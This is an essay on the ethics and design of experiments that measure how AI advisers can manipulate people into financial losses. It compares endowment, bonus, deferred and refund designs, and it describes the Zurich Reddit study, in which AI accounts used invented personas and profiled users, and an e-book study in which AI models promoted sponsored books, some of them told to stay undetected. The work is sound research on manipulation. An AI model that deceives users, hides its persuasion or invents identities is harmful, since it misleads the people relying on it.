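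Exclusion is often the simplest safeguard. The University of Oregon advises researchers to screen out people for whom the risks would be unacceptably high, and Sabour and colleagues did this in their study of hypothetical purchases. Excluding these people is hard to object to in a single study, but if every team does it, nobody will know how much money an AI could take from them.

Gambling researchers face a similar problem even when they pay participants only for their time. *The Effect of Research Compensation on Gambling* (2022) mentions evidence that gamblers with little money tend to spend newly acquired money on gambling. The argument for paying them anyway is that they are autonomous and responsible for their own choices. If a study of AI advice included people with gambling problems, the researchers would have to consider what participants might do with their winnings as well as what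 they might lose.

One compromise would be to recruit both vulnerable and less vulnerable people for a version without real losses, and compare the results. Researchers would learn whether some groups are easier to manipulate, but not how much of their own money people in those groups would lose.

### Research outside the federal rules

The federal rules cover research that a US federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A technology company that pays for its own study of chatbots generally falls outside them. A shop that tries two sales scripts on its customers to see which sells more usually does too, although consumer law still applies. The customers may lose real money, and the shop doesn't need an ethics board's approval. University researchers who want to study the same scripts may face much stricter limits than the businesses that use them.

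Akbulut and colleagues ran their experiments under the supervision of Google DeepMind's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee (HuBREC), an internal board chaired by independent academics. University boards are largely internal as well. Federal rules require them to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other connection to the institution, and bar members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest. A company can choose to follow the same rules, but it can also stop following them later.

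A company may also have a commercial interest in the results. Google had already published some of the manipulation findings in safety documents for its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, and a result that made the model look dangerous could have been inconvenient for the company. However, an ethics board's main job is to protect participants, not to judge whether a company reports its findings fairly.

HuBREC doesn't seem to have been lax about financial harm, since the researchers held themselves to a stricter standard on it than the Belmont Report requires.

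### The Reddit experiment

A university's ethics process can also fail to protect people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to post more than 1,700 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Users didn't know they were arguing with an AI or taking part in a study. Some accounts had invented identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, another AI model guessed personal details such as the user's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts, to tailor the argument to that user.

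The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers defended the secrecy because asking for consent would, they said, have made the experiment unfeasible, and they said a university ethics committee had approved it. The university later said the committee had considered the project exceptionally challenging. The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers then switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

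A board under the US federal rules has more power. It can reject a study, and the institution's officials can't overrule that decision. Researchers must also get approval before changing their procedures, except to remove an immediate hazard to participants. But a US board can waive consent if it finds that the risk is minimal and the study meets the other conditions. The moderators reported that the university had described the risks of the Reddit experiment as minimal, and a US board that agreed might also have approved it.

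The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. Many users were angry, and Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced legal demands. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. Nobody had lost money, but people objected to being used in an experiment without their knowledge and to the invented personal stories. A board that considers only the size of a possible loss would miss both objections.

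### Manipulation research under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, not research ethics, but it could still affect a manipulation study. As adopted in 2024, Article 5's ban on significantly harmful manipulation covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The Act's introductory recitals include financial interests among the things significant harm can affect. They don't give a sum, but losing a $10 endowment is very unlikely to qualify as significant harm.

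The Act also does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An adviser that a university built only for its experiment would seem to qualify. Most researchers, however, give special instructions to a commercial model such as Gemini or Claude. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers an adviser that exists only for research but runs on a commercial model.

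A second exclusion covers research and testing before a system reaches the market or enters service, which should help a company studying an unreleased model. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. An online experiment with invented funds and recruited participants looks like a simulation, but testing a manipulative adviser on a bank's real customers would not be one.

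The Act has special rules for real-world tests of the high-risk systems it lists, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Companies generally need participants' informed consent, and they remain liable for any damage. The 2024 list doesn't name AI investment advisers, so these rules may not apply to them. The ban on manipulation would still apply to a real-world test likely to cause significant harm, even if participants had agreed to take part.

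## How can a loss count without leaving anyone poorer?

Long before anyone tested AI advisers, economists studying how people respond to losses needed alternatives to real ones, which participants and ethics boards both dislike. In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, Thaler and Johnson (1990) at first gave people a small chance of really losing money. Only a third of those invited agreed to take part, and they had an unusually strong taste for risk, according to Etchart-Vincent's survey of how economists pay participants, *Expériences de laboratoire en économie et incitations monétaires*. Thaler and Johnson then cut the chance of a loss to 4%, offered losers a further experiment in which they could win the money back, and promised a bonus to anyone still behind after that. Cautious people signed up after these changes, but participants no longer faced real losses.

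Even if an ethics board allowed a study that risked people's savings on an AI's advice, the study would probably have the same problem, because the people who volunteered would be those least worried about losing money.

Researchers have five main ways to make a loss matter without causing one. The table applies them to the imaginary adviser study. In each case the participant receives a $4 fee, and the adviser persuades her to give up $6.

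| Design | Where the $6 comes from | Her position afterwards | What researchers give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment | $10 handed over at the start | $8 richer | Ownership, because the money was a gift |
| Earned endowment | $10 paid for half an hour's work | $8 richer, but mostly unpaid for the work | Some ownership |
| Prepaid endowment | $10 she received a month ago | $8 richer over the month, $2 poorer on the day | A little ownership, and the people who don't come back |
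| Bonus forfeiture | A $10 bonus she expects at the end | $8 richer | Ownership, because she never holds the money |
| Cancelled payment | Her own bank account, as far as she knows | $4 richer | Truthfulness and the final act of paying |

### An endowment handed over at the start

In the simplest design, researchers give the participant $10, tell her that she will keep whatever is left, and let her keep it. They may still hide the adviser's goal, but they don't have to lie about her pay.

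The drawback is cost, because participants can lose only what the researchers have given them. Suppose each group has 100 people with $10 each, and the control group keeps 90% of its money while the manipulated group keeps 40%. The researchers would pay out $1,300 on top of the fees, or $65,000 if they raised the endowment to $500. They would also save money whenever the adviser succeeded, which is awkward because they are supposed to protect participants.

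Researchers can save money by paying only a few participants, or by paying everyone a fraction of the stated amounts. Etchart-Vincent warns that participants may then mentally scale down the amounts too. She describes a version by Michèle Cohen, Jean-Yves Jaffray and Tanios Saïd, who told participants that a few of them, drawn at random, would play out one choice about gains and one about losses. Anyone drawn would also receive 1,000 francs, equal to the largest possible loss. The three expected participants to ignore this money when choosing, because anyone drawn would get it whatever they chose. But a participant who thinks she is unlikely to be drawn has little reason to choose carefully.

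The main objection to endowments is that people take more risks with money they have just won. Thaler and Johnson found this in experiments with real money and called it the house-money effect, after the gamblers' expression for betting with the casino's cash. They argued that people count a loss as a smaller gain until the winnings run out. A participant who starts with $10 and loses $6 may feel that she has won $4.

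Both this explanation and the effect itself are disputed. Etchart-Vincent cites research suggesting that an early win may just put people in a good mood. Etchart-Vincent also cites an experiment by the economist Hans Binswanger in which people made much the same choices whether they were given money beforehand or paid afterwards. People may also treat an endowment differently from winnings because it is a gift.

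The house-money effect could make the adviser look either more or less dangerous than it is. Suppose that people risking their own money would keep $9.50 of every $10 without the adviser and $8 after talking to it. The adviser would cost them $1.50, so a $5 gap in a study with an endowment would exaggerate the danger. But free money might also make the control group careless. If the control group kept only $6 and the manipulated group $4, the study would find a $2 gap, even if the same adviser could take $5 from people who were as careful as usual.

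Thaler and Johnson also found a break-even effect, where people who have lost money are especially drawn to options that could bring them back to where they started. An adviser could exploit this by presenting a second bad investment as a way to recover from the first. A study would not detect this tactic if each participant made only one decision.

### Real, covered and imaginary losses compared

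The house-money objection matters only if people treat a loss from an endowment differently from other losses. *Monetary incentives in the loss domain and behavior toward risk* (Etchart-Vincent and l'Haridon, 2011) tested this with 46 participants, who chose between lotteries under three conditions: real losses, losses covered by an endowment received at the start of the session, and hypothetical losses.

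The researchers made the real losses acceptable partly by mixing them with gains. In the session with real losses, participants could expect on average to lose about €3.80 and gain about €5.80, and to receive about €17 from the whole experiment. Nobody could lose more than €20 in that session. The researchers picked one choice about losses at random and carried it out, so participants had reason to take every choice seriously. Beforehand, they told participants only that the research team would not keep any money lost. Afterwards, they asked those who had lost money to choose a charity to receive it.

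Seventeen people lost money in that session, about €8 each on average, and two of them lost the full €20. Economists use this condition as the benchmark for real losses, but after all their other earnings from the experiment, only two participants were out of pocket, by less than €5.

Participants' willingness to take risks with losses did not differ significantly between the three conditions. With gains, their real and hypothetical choices differed significantly. Etchart-Vincent and l'Haridon concluded that using real money may matter more for gains than for losses.

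If this result holds generally, an endowment is a good substitute for a real loss, and so is imaginary money. But 46 people are too few to rule out moderate differences. Participants could also expect to come out ahead in the real condition, so they may have felt fairly safe, which would make it resemble the endowment condition. The real losses always came before the covered ones, so people who had just lost money might have tried to win it back in the endowment session. However, the researchers found that the 17 losers behaved no differently in that session from everyone else.

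The experiment also included a test of whether people mentally add the endowment to their losses. Suppose a participant has a €20 endowment and faces a 25% chance of losing all of it. If she adds the two together, she has a 75% chance of ending up with €20 and a 25% chance of ending up with nothing. Researchers can ask what certain loss she would accept instead of the gamble. If she says €6, she should value a gamble with a 75% chance of gaining €20 at €20 − €6 = €14. If she gives it a different value, she has not simply merged the endowment with the loss. Researchers testing an AI adviser could put the same questions to their control group to find out whether the endowment feels like house money to those participants.

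However, these participants chose between lotteries with known odds, and nobody tried to persuade them, so the experiment is better evidence about how people weigh losses than about how they resist pressure.

### Making people earn it

Researchers can try to make an endowment feel less like a gift by having participants work for it. In the adviser study, a participant might spend half an hour labelling images for $10 and then decide how to invest her wages.

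*Further Reflections on Prospect Theory* (Laury and Holt, 2005) used this approach with 253 people at Georgia State University. Participants who would face real losses first earned an average of $43 in an unrelated experiment, while those who would face hypothetical losses received a flat $45 for taking part. Everyone then made ten choices between a safer lottery, with a loss of either $3.20 or $4, and a riskier one, with a loss of either 20 cents or $7.70. They also made ten matching choices about gains. In a version with stakes 15 times as high, people could lose up to $115.50, so the researchers first let those facing real losses earn about $140 each.

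On average, real money made little difference to how people handled losses:

| Safer choices, out of ten | Real money | Hypothetical money |
|---|---|---|
| Small losses | 5.21 | 4.98 |
| Large losses | 5.22 | 5.13 |
| Small gains | 5.91 | 5.53 |
| Large gains | 6.31 | 5.69 |

The averages don't show how individuals differed. Prospect theory, the account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, predicts that people will play safe with gains but gamble to avoid losses. With small stakes, 26% of participants did both when the money was hypothetical, compared with 13% when it was real. With higher stakes, the figures were 19% and 9%. Among people who played safe with small gains, just over half gambled on losses when the money was hypothetical, compared with about a fifth when it was real.

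This is somewhat at odds with Etchart-Vincent and l'Haridon's result. Both studies found that average behaviour towards losses was much the same with real and imaginary money, but Laury and Holt's data suggest that different people can be taking the risks even when the average is the same. This could matter a good deal for research on manipulation, because a study with imaginary losses might get the average roughly right and still misidentify who is vulnerable.

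Laury and Holt had participants earn their money, hoping they would not see it as a windfall, but did not compare earned money with a gift. They did find that earlier earnings can affect later choices. They gave the large hypothetical lotteries to 32 people who had just earned an average of $132. This group made an average of 4.91 safer choices about gains, compared with 5.69 among people without such earnings. For losses, the averages were much closer, at 5.31 and 5.13. Earned money may therefore still influence people's choices, although its effect on choices about losses seems small.

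Hvide and Odean (2023), in *Easy Money, Cheap Talk, or Peeling Spuds*, gave some participants a windfall and had others earn the same amount through physical work. They describe the resulting differences in risk taking as "dramatic" and think these differences cast doubt on conclusions about risk drawn from earlier experiments with endowments.

Putting earned money at risk raises an ethical problem that risking a gift doesn't. A participant who loses $6 of her $10 wages has worked half an hour for $4, even though she still leaves richer than she came. An ethics board could reasonably object that the researchers had taken back her pay. The researchers could answer this by paying separately for the work, but then the $10 at risk would be a gift again.

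### Paying months in advance

People may come to see money as their own if they have had it for a while. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2006), in *Averting risk in the face of large losses*, built an experiment on this idea. Students at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona took a quiz and received between €30 and €90 in cash, depending on their scores. The researchers told them they would be called back months later for a session in which they could lose money, and the students signed a promise to come.

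Four months later, 21 of 24 students returned for one version of the experiment and 34 of 36 for the other. They chose between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss, for amounts from €3 to €90. In the first version, one choice was between giving up €18 for certain and taking a 20% chance of losing €90. In the second, the chance of losing was 80% and the certain loss was correspondingly larger. Nobody could lose more than she had received for the quiz. The researchers then drew one amount at random for each student and collected what she owed. Some of the students with heavy losses needed a few days to pay, but all of them did.

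Students often accepted the gamble for a few euros but mostly avoided it when the amounts were large. The evidence at €90 is weak because only six students in the first version and eight in the second had earned enough to face that choice.

Before learning their results, the students answered an anonymous questionnaire about how losing would feel. In the first version, 59% expected it to be very painful because the money was theirs. Another 21% expected no pain because the money "was not actually theirs". Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre took this as indirect evidence that the delay had mostly worked. They also asked 107 other students to compare two men who won and then lost the same sums. One lost the money the day he won it, the other several weeks later. Seventy-one thought the man who lost it the same day would be happier.

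These answers can't show that the delay changed anyone's choices, because every student in the experiment had waited four months. *Loss Aversion in the Laboratory* (Morrison and Oxoby, 2014) compared students who had a one-week delay with students who had none. Around 55 students at the University of Calgary each earned $20 in a quiz. One group decided immediately whether to risk the money, while the other took the cash home and had to bring $20 back a week later.

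Both groups then made ten choices between keeping $20 and taking a lottery that paid either $35 or $3.50. The chance of winning $35 rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. On average, students who decided at once switched to the lottery at choice 5.42, while those who had taken the money home switched at 7.93. The groups had answered similarly on an earlier set of hypothetical lotteries, so the take-home group was probably not more cautious to begin with. Everyone in that group reported bringing different notes from the ones they had received, which suggests that they had spent the original money and were now risking their own.

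Morrison and Oxoby conclude that ordinary experiments underestimate people's reluctance to take risks with their own money. If they are right, studies with endowments or bonuses may make people look easier to talk into a gamble than they are. Their result seems to conflict with Etchart-Vincent and l'Haridon's finding that an endowment made no significant difference. One possible reason for the difference is that the students in Calgary who had to bring money from home could not expect other gains to cover their losses.

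If the participant in the imaginary adviser study received her $10 a month before the session, she would hand over $6 on the day, collect her $4 fee and go home $2 poorer than she was that morning. Over the whole month she would still be $8 ahead, so whether she suffered a real loss depends on whether the study began with the session or with the $10 payment. An ethics board might not be satisfied with counting over the month, since the delay is useful to researchers only if it makes losing hurt more. The delay would also be harder on poorer participants, who are more likely to have spent the $10 and to need the $6 for something else.

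The design also depends on participants coming back to a study that may take their money. The students and researchers in Barcelona knew where to find each other, but an online worker could keep the $10 and ignore the next invitation. Researchers could hold the money in an account in her name until the second session, but she would not be able to spend it in the meantime, and the chance to spend money may be part of what makes it feel like one's own.

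### Giving up a promised bonus

Most online researchers promise a bonus and then let the participant give some of it up, so they never have to collect money. Akbulut and colleagues did this in their policy and health tasks. In the adviser study, the participant would expect a $10 bonus, agree to spend $6 of it on the adviser's "premium analysis", and receive $4 along with her fee.

This design is cheap to administer and can be run without deception, provided that the premium analysis exists and the researchers deduct what they said they would. It also resembles a purchase more closely than a lottery does, since the participant pays and gets something in return.

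A participant who forfeits a bonus gives up money she has never held. The Calgary students who decided straight away were in much the same position, since they had not yet received their $20, and they took the lottery at considerably worse odds than those who had to bring cash from home. The comparison can't separate the effect of holding the money from the effect of waiting a week, but bonus forfeiture involves neither.

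How researchers describe the bonus may matter too. They could tell a participant that she has a $10 bonus and may lose $6 of it, or that she has a $4 bonus and may earn $6 more, and the possible payments would be the same. Laury and Holt discuss two earlier studies with real money in which people tended to play safe when researchers described the outcomes as gains, and to gamble when the same outcomes were described as losses from an initial sum. They caution that the larger initial sum may itself have encouraged people to gamble. Either way, an AI's apparent influence on a particular choice could depend partly on how the bonus is worded, so researchers would need to use the same wording for the control group and be careful about comparing studies that used different wordings.

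### Payments that researchers cancel

Researchers can also lead participants to believe that they are risking their own money when they aren't. In 1990, the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker told participants that he would choose seven of them at random to play a lottery in which they could lose money. He told the seven only after they had played that they would not have to pay. Schoemaker found that choices about supposedly real losses were very close to choices about hypothetical ones. Etchart-Vincent calls this good news, because she doubts that anyone could use the trick twice. Participants who have heard about it will expect not to have to pay.

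In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019) applied the same idea to a purchase. They studied dark patterns, which are interface designs that confuse or manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. Participants first completed a survey about privacy. They then saw a screen that supposedly calculated their "privacy propensity score", and were told they were unusually concerned about privacy.

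The next step made the purchase seem real. According to Strahilevitz (2022), the researchers told participants that they had identified them from their phone number, IP address and other information. They said they had partnered with the country's largest identity-theft protection company and already signed each participant up for a data protection plan. After a free trial, participants would pay a monthly fee, though they could cancel at any time. The researchers randomly assigned people to a control version of the offer, one with mild dark patterns, or one with aggressive dark patterns.

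The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* reports that participants believed their money was at stake, but the researchers never took any payment and fully debriefed everyone at the end. People who saw the aggressive version were about four times as likely to subscribe.

Of the five designs, this one comes closest to what manipulation researchers want to study, because participants believed they would pay the fee with their own money. Luguri and Strahilevitz tested screens rather than a chatbot, but researchers could easily replace the screens with an AI that sells the plan in conversation.

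This approach requires researchers to tell participants several lies, including one about money, and these can do harm before the debriefing. A participant told that strangers have identified her and passed her details to a company may be more upset by that than by the fee. Prolific prohibits pretending to collect personal data, so researchers who recruit there might have to drop this claim. Participants would then have less reason to believe that anyone could charge them.

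The free trial also makes it unclear what people thought they were agreeing to. Some may have accepted because they planned to cancel before the first payment. In real life, some of them would forget and pay for months, and others would cancel in time and lose nothing. The researchers ended the subscription at once so that no one paid the fee, but this meant they could not learn who would have cancelled in time.

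Researchers who imitate fraud face the same limit. In a mock-fraud study, they might phone older adults, pose as officials, and count how many agree to pay a fictitious fine, stopping before anyone hands over money or bank details. In a phishing test, they can send a fake AI-written email and record who clicks a link to a harmless page. Researchers can use these methods to observe how people behave when they don't know they are in a study, which they can't do with any of the endowment or bonus designs. But the methods can also alarm people who never agreed to take part.

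A click or a promise to pay is several steps away from a loss. The person has to find her card, perhaps get past a warning from her bank, and not change her mind or tell her daughter about the call. Suppose that 40 of 100 people agree to pay after talking to a manipulative AI, compared with 10 of 100 in a control group. If only 20 of those 40 and 8 of those 10 would have paid, the AI would have produced 12 extra payments instead of 30. People who agree under pressure may well be more likely to back out after the conversation, and a study that stops at the agreement can't measure how many would.

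## Can researchers repay a loss afterwards?

Researchers could let a payment go through and return the money later, instead of stopping the study when someone agrees to pay. They would then see the whole decision, including any second thoughts, and nobody would end up poorer. But participants who expect a refund have little to lose, and hiding the refund means withholding information about their pay.

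### Four ways to repay

Imagine Ruth, Dev and Joan talk to the investment adviser, each with the usual $4 fee and $10 endowment. Before the conversation, each makes a provisional choice between the two funds, so the researchers know roughly what each would have chosen without advice. The bad fund then loses everything people put into it, and the sound fund returns the full amount.

Ruth starts with all her money in the sound fund, but the adviser talks her into moving it to the bad one, and she loses $10. Dev starts with $7 in the sound fund and ends with $2 there. Joan ignores the adviser and keeps her $10. Their provisional choices would have left them with an average of $9 each, the same as the control group, but their final choices leave them with an average of $4.

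The table shows what each of them would take home on top of the fee.

| Form of repayment | Ruth | Dev | Joan | Baseline it restores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2 | $10 | – |
| Full bonus for everyone | $10 | $10 | $10 | The endowment |
| Top-up to the control group's average | $9 | $9 | $10 | What people keep on average without the adviser |
| Return of each person's own loss | $10 | $7 | $10 | The person's own choice before the advice |
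| Fresh choice after debriefing | $10 | $6 | $10 | A decision made with the truth about the adviser |

Paying everyone the full bonus is simplest, because researchers don't have to work out who lost what, or why. It costs $18 for these three people, which covers the $15 they lost because of the adviser and the $3 Dev would have lost anyway. *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (2025) used this method. The researchers told participants that their pay depended on performance, to create a sense of pressure and risk. They then paid everyone $50 and explained the deception in a debriefing form.

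With a top-up, researchers pay anyone in the manipulated group who kept less than $9 the difference. Ruth still ends up with $1 less than she would have kept without the manipulation, and Dev ends up with $2 more. A control participant who kept only $5 through her own bad choice gets nothing extra, which the researchers might find hard to explain to her.

Returning each person's own loss costs exactly $15, but only because the researchers know the provisional choices. If they measured losses from the $10 endowment instead, this method would pay the same as the full bonus. A provisional choice doesn't always show what someone would have chosen without advice, because people sometimes change their minds on their own. Making one may also make people harder to persuade.

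To offer a fresh choice, researchers reveal the adviser's goal and let everyone divide the $10 again. They have to do this before revealing how the funds performed, or everyone will pick the winner. The table assumes that Ruth returns to the sound fund but that Dev, who still finds some of the adviser's arguments convincing, leaves $4 in the bad one. He ends up with less than his provisional choice would have paid, because a fresh choice doesn't guarantee anyone a particular sum.

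### How expecting repayment reduces the stakes

Expecting repayment weakens the stakes just as doubting the payment rule does. If a participant could lose an amount *L* and thinks the researchers will repay it with probability *q*, her expected loss is (1 − *q*)*L*.

If *q* is one half, a $10 loss counts as only $5 in her decision. If the researchers announce that they will repay everyone and she believes them, *q* is 1 and she has nothing at stake. The formula holds only if she weighs a loss in proportion to its probability, and an anxious person might give more weight than that to even a small chance of losing $10.

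A partial repayment lowers the stakes. If the researchers announced a top-up to $9, the best and worst outcomes would be only $1 apart.

As a compromise, researchers could announce that they will repay a randomly chosen half of the people who lose money. This would cut the expected loss from a bad choice from $10 to $5, but people who lost $10 would still end up $5 short on average. Doubling the endowment to $20 would bring the expected loss back to $10, but it would also raise the average unrepaid loss to $10. As long as participants know the true chance of repayment, the loss they expect from a bad choice equals the loss they will bear on average. Repayment can protect them without weakening the stakes only if they underestimate the chance of repayment.

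Researchers can avoid this problem with a payment that does not depend on anyone's choice. If a pilot study shows that the adviser costs people $5 on average, they could add $5 to the pay of everyone in the manipulated group. Ruth would get $5, Dev $7 and Joan $15, for an average of $9, the same as the control group. A bad choice could still cost each of them $10. The researchers could tell all participants beforehand that some would receive an extra $5 whatever they chose, without revealing who. But Ruth would still be $5 worse off than without the adviser, and Joan would gain $5 although she had lost nothing. The extra money might also make people more careless with their endowments.

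### Keeping the repayment secret

If participants have no idea that they will get their money back, *q* is close to zero and the stakes still feel real. Schoemaker's experiment, in which he cancelled people's losses after they had played, offers some evidence for this. In *Are Risk-Attitudes Related Across Domains and Response Modes?* (1990), he reported that people became more cautious about losses, but not about gains, when they believed the money was real. The difference seems to have been small, but it is what one would expect if people thought they could really lose.

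In *Monetary incentives in the loss domain and behavior toward risk*, Etchart-Vincent and l'Haridon consider Schoemaker's procedure ethically acceptable in that nobody really lost money. They still think it has considerable drawbacks, because it relies on deception and could make participants distrust later experiments with losses.

Whether a secret repayment involves a lie depends on what the researchers said. In the web security study, the researchers said that pay would depend on performance, but it didn't. In the adviser study, the researchers could tell Ruth that she will keep whatever is left of her $10. After she loses all of it, they could pay her nothing and then surprise her with a $10 gift. Everything they told her would be true, but she would still have chosen while falsely believing that a bad choice would leave her with less money.

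A planned gift would probably count as deception by omission under Krawczyk's definition, because researchers keep it secret so that knowing about it won't change people's choices. Gneezy's looser proposed rule for online studies might permit it, since that rule allows some misleading omissions. An unplanned gift would not be deceptive, because researchers who decided to repay people only after being surprised by how much they had lost would have hidden nothing. But they couldn't do this routinely, because in the next study they would already expect to repay people. An ethics board that wanted to see a repayment plan in advance would also rule out unplanned gifts.

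Ruth has little reason to complain about the money, since she accepted the risk of losing $10 and did not lose it. Joan has more reason, because she took care over her decision and left with no more than Ruth did. So does someone who declined to take part because she couldn't afford to lose. She would have been $14 richer if she had known about the gift and joined. The researchers' silence affected her decision too, and she will never receive a debriefing.

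A secret repayment can also affect later studies, as economists' public-good argument predicts. If regular participants learn that researchers have repaid losses in three out of ten studies, they may reasonably set *q* at 0.3 and treat a $10 loss in the next study as a $7 one. Prolific already tells participants that potential bonuses may not be real, so they might well suspect the same of potential losses.

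### Does a refund settle the complaint?

Ruth may get her $10 back and still be angry that the adviser invented a deadline to hurry her and that the researchers told it to promote the bad fund. A refund makes up for the outcome harm but not the process harm. The adviser tried the same tactics on Joan, but the first three forms of repayment give her nothing because she kept all her money. If repayment were meant to compensate people for being manipulated, Joan would have a claim too, at least for the attempt.

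Researchers could pay everyone who talked to the adviser extra for the manipulation itself, though it is hard to say how much. A refund should satisfy people who minded only the loss, and there may be many of them, given the evidence that participants rarely resent deception. But those who object to being manipulated without their agreement are unlikely to consider $10 enough.

A fresh choice comes closer to answering their complaint, because it lets the person remake the decision that the manipulation interfered with. The new choice still depends on the debriefing, which may not remove every false belief the adviser created.

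### A second choice in the e-book experiment

The e-book study by Salvi and colleagues shows how a fresh choice works. They recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US, and each picked one book to receive after the study from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books people saw to be sponsored, so sponsored books were no worse on average than the others.

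One group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The other four groups talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one of these groups, the AI put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, it actively promoted the sponsored books. One of those three groups was not told about the promotion, another saw a warning and labels, and in the third the AI was instructed to be subtle enough to avoid detection.

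| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book before debriefing | Kept the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chat, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chat, subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

If people had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Search barely exceeded that figure, and AI persuasion nearly tripled it. Only 22.3% of people in the main persuasion group reported noticing any bias.

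The AI rarely made things up about the books. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the AI had added caveats to its descriptions of the other books, though this correlation may partly reflect differences between the conversations. Such tactics would make a loss hard to calculate, because nobody knows which book a participant would have picked if the AI had described them all evenly.

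The researchers offered $1 as the alternative to the book because almost everyone in a pilot had taken $2, which would have made differences between the groups hard to detect. With $1, about 35% kept the book, which left room for the share to rise or fall.

Most people preferred $1 to a book, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. Many may not have wanted the book very much. Others may have doubted that it would arrive, since they had all agreed to take part in studies involving deception.

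Before the debriefing, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they kept their book. By this measure, the AI changed which book people chose without making them value it less. But they still believed what the AI had told them, so their second choice is more informative.

After the debriefing revealed which books were sponsored, the overall share of participants keeping the book fell from 35.6% to 31.6%. Ninety-seven people switched to the dollar, and 17 switched to the book. The share fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion group and by about three in the neutral chat group. In the search group it fell by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant, so being asked twice cannot explain much of the change.

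The five-point fall understates how often people gave up their book, because only those who had kept it could do so. In the main persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 152 who had kept their book gave it up, or about one in six. The share fell by just as much among people who had seen the warning and labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that these people learned more from the full debriefing than from the labels.

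After the debriefing, people in the main persuasion group kept their book about as often as people in the search group, so the AI may have done little harm for a refund to repair. However, a single $1 offer is a crude test because it can't distinguish a person who values her book at $2 from one who values hers at $6.

Only the second choice affected anyone's pay, so the first was hypothetical, though participants had no obvious reason to think so. If they had known they would choose again, they would have had less reason to take the first choice seriously.

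### The books that never arrived

After collecting their data, Salvi and colleagues discovered that they couldn't deliver the books. Instead, they reimbursed people who had kept a book for its retail price, between $2.99 and $10, and encouraged them to buy it themselves. They argue that this did not affect the results, because both they and the participants had expected the books to arrive. For the same reason, the researchers hadn't lied when they promised the books.

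The change was worse for the roughly 1,380 people who had taken the dollar. They had turned down a book, but the alternative turned out to be cash, probably about $7.40 on average. Hardly anyone would knowingly choose $1 over $7.40. Salvi and colleagues do not report paying these people anything extra.

Whether the researchers owed more to the participants who took the dollar depends on the baseline. These participants received what they had been promised and gave up something they apparently valued at less than $1. But they ended up about $6.40 worse off than those who kept their book. Making up that difference for everyone who took the dollar would have cost around $8,800, more than twice what the researchers paid all 2,012 participants in basic fees.

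The 97 people who switched to the dollar after the debriefing have the strongest claim to repayment. They had just learned that the researchers might have steered their choice, so they reversed it, and each received about $6.40 less than if they had kept their book. Nobody intended this or could have foreseen it, but paying the difference to these 97 people alone would have cost only about $620.

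### What US rules require

US federal rules do not require institutions to compensate people injured in research. For studies with more than minimal risk, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011, 2021) requires researchers to tell participants whether compensation or medical treatment is available if they are injured. Consent forms may not waive participants' legal rights or release researchers from liability for negligence.

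Many US research institutions don't promise to compensate injured participants. *Research-Related Injury Compensation Policies of U.S. Research Institutions* (Resnik, Parasidis and colleagues, 2014) examined the 2012 policies of 169 of the best-funded institutions and found that 51.2% offered no compensation and only 3.8% offered it unconditionally. Among institutions that did no clinical research, such as universities without a medical school, 80.9% offered none. Resnik and colleagues counted paying for immediate medical care as compensation, and only two institutions offered anything more. Some may pay more in individual cases, out of compassion or to avoid a lawsuit, but a participant who lost money to an AI adviser could not rely on that.

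The disclosure rule seems to have been written with physical injuries in mind, so it is unclear whether losing money counts as an injury. If an ethics board decided that it did, the consent form for a study with more than minimal risk would have to mention any planned repayment, which would raise *q* and weaken the stakes. The rule would not apply to a minimal-risk study, so researchers could more easily keep a repayment secret when the losses were too small for it to matter much.

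## Can manipulation be studied without lying to participants?

Secret repayment and falsely calling an adviser impartial both work only while participants believe something untrue. Some designs avoid false statements. In three, participants know that the adviser may be biased or that some of what they see is invented. Two others don't use ordinary participants; one sends trained buyers to real advisers, and the other simulates the customer on a computer.

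### Telling participants the odds

In the imaginary study, the researchers could build two advisers, one that tries to help and one that promotes the bad fund. They would assign each participant an adviser at random and tell everyone that there is a 50% chance that theirs will try to mislead them. Participants wouldn't know which adviser they had, but they would know that the researchers were withholding this, so the omission is much milder than the ones economists object to. It also differs from authorised deception, because nothing the researchers say is false.

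Some of the economists surveyed by Charness and colleagues suggested telling participants the probabilities in similar situations. For example, 22 proposed replacing surprise rounds with a warning that the experiment might continue. The quiz experiment described earlier came close to this design. Its participants were warned that their chat partner might not be helpful, but they were not told the odds.

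The odds affect what the results mean. Suppose the honest adviser always recommends the sound fund, the misleading one always recommends the bad fund, and participants have no other way to tell the funds apart. As before, the sound fund returns everything and the bad fund loses everything.

| Chance that the adviser is misleading | Average kept of $10 by following the advice | Participants needed for 100 to meet the misleading adviser |
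|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9 | 1,000 |
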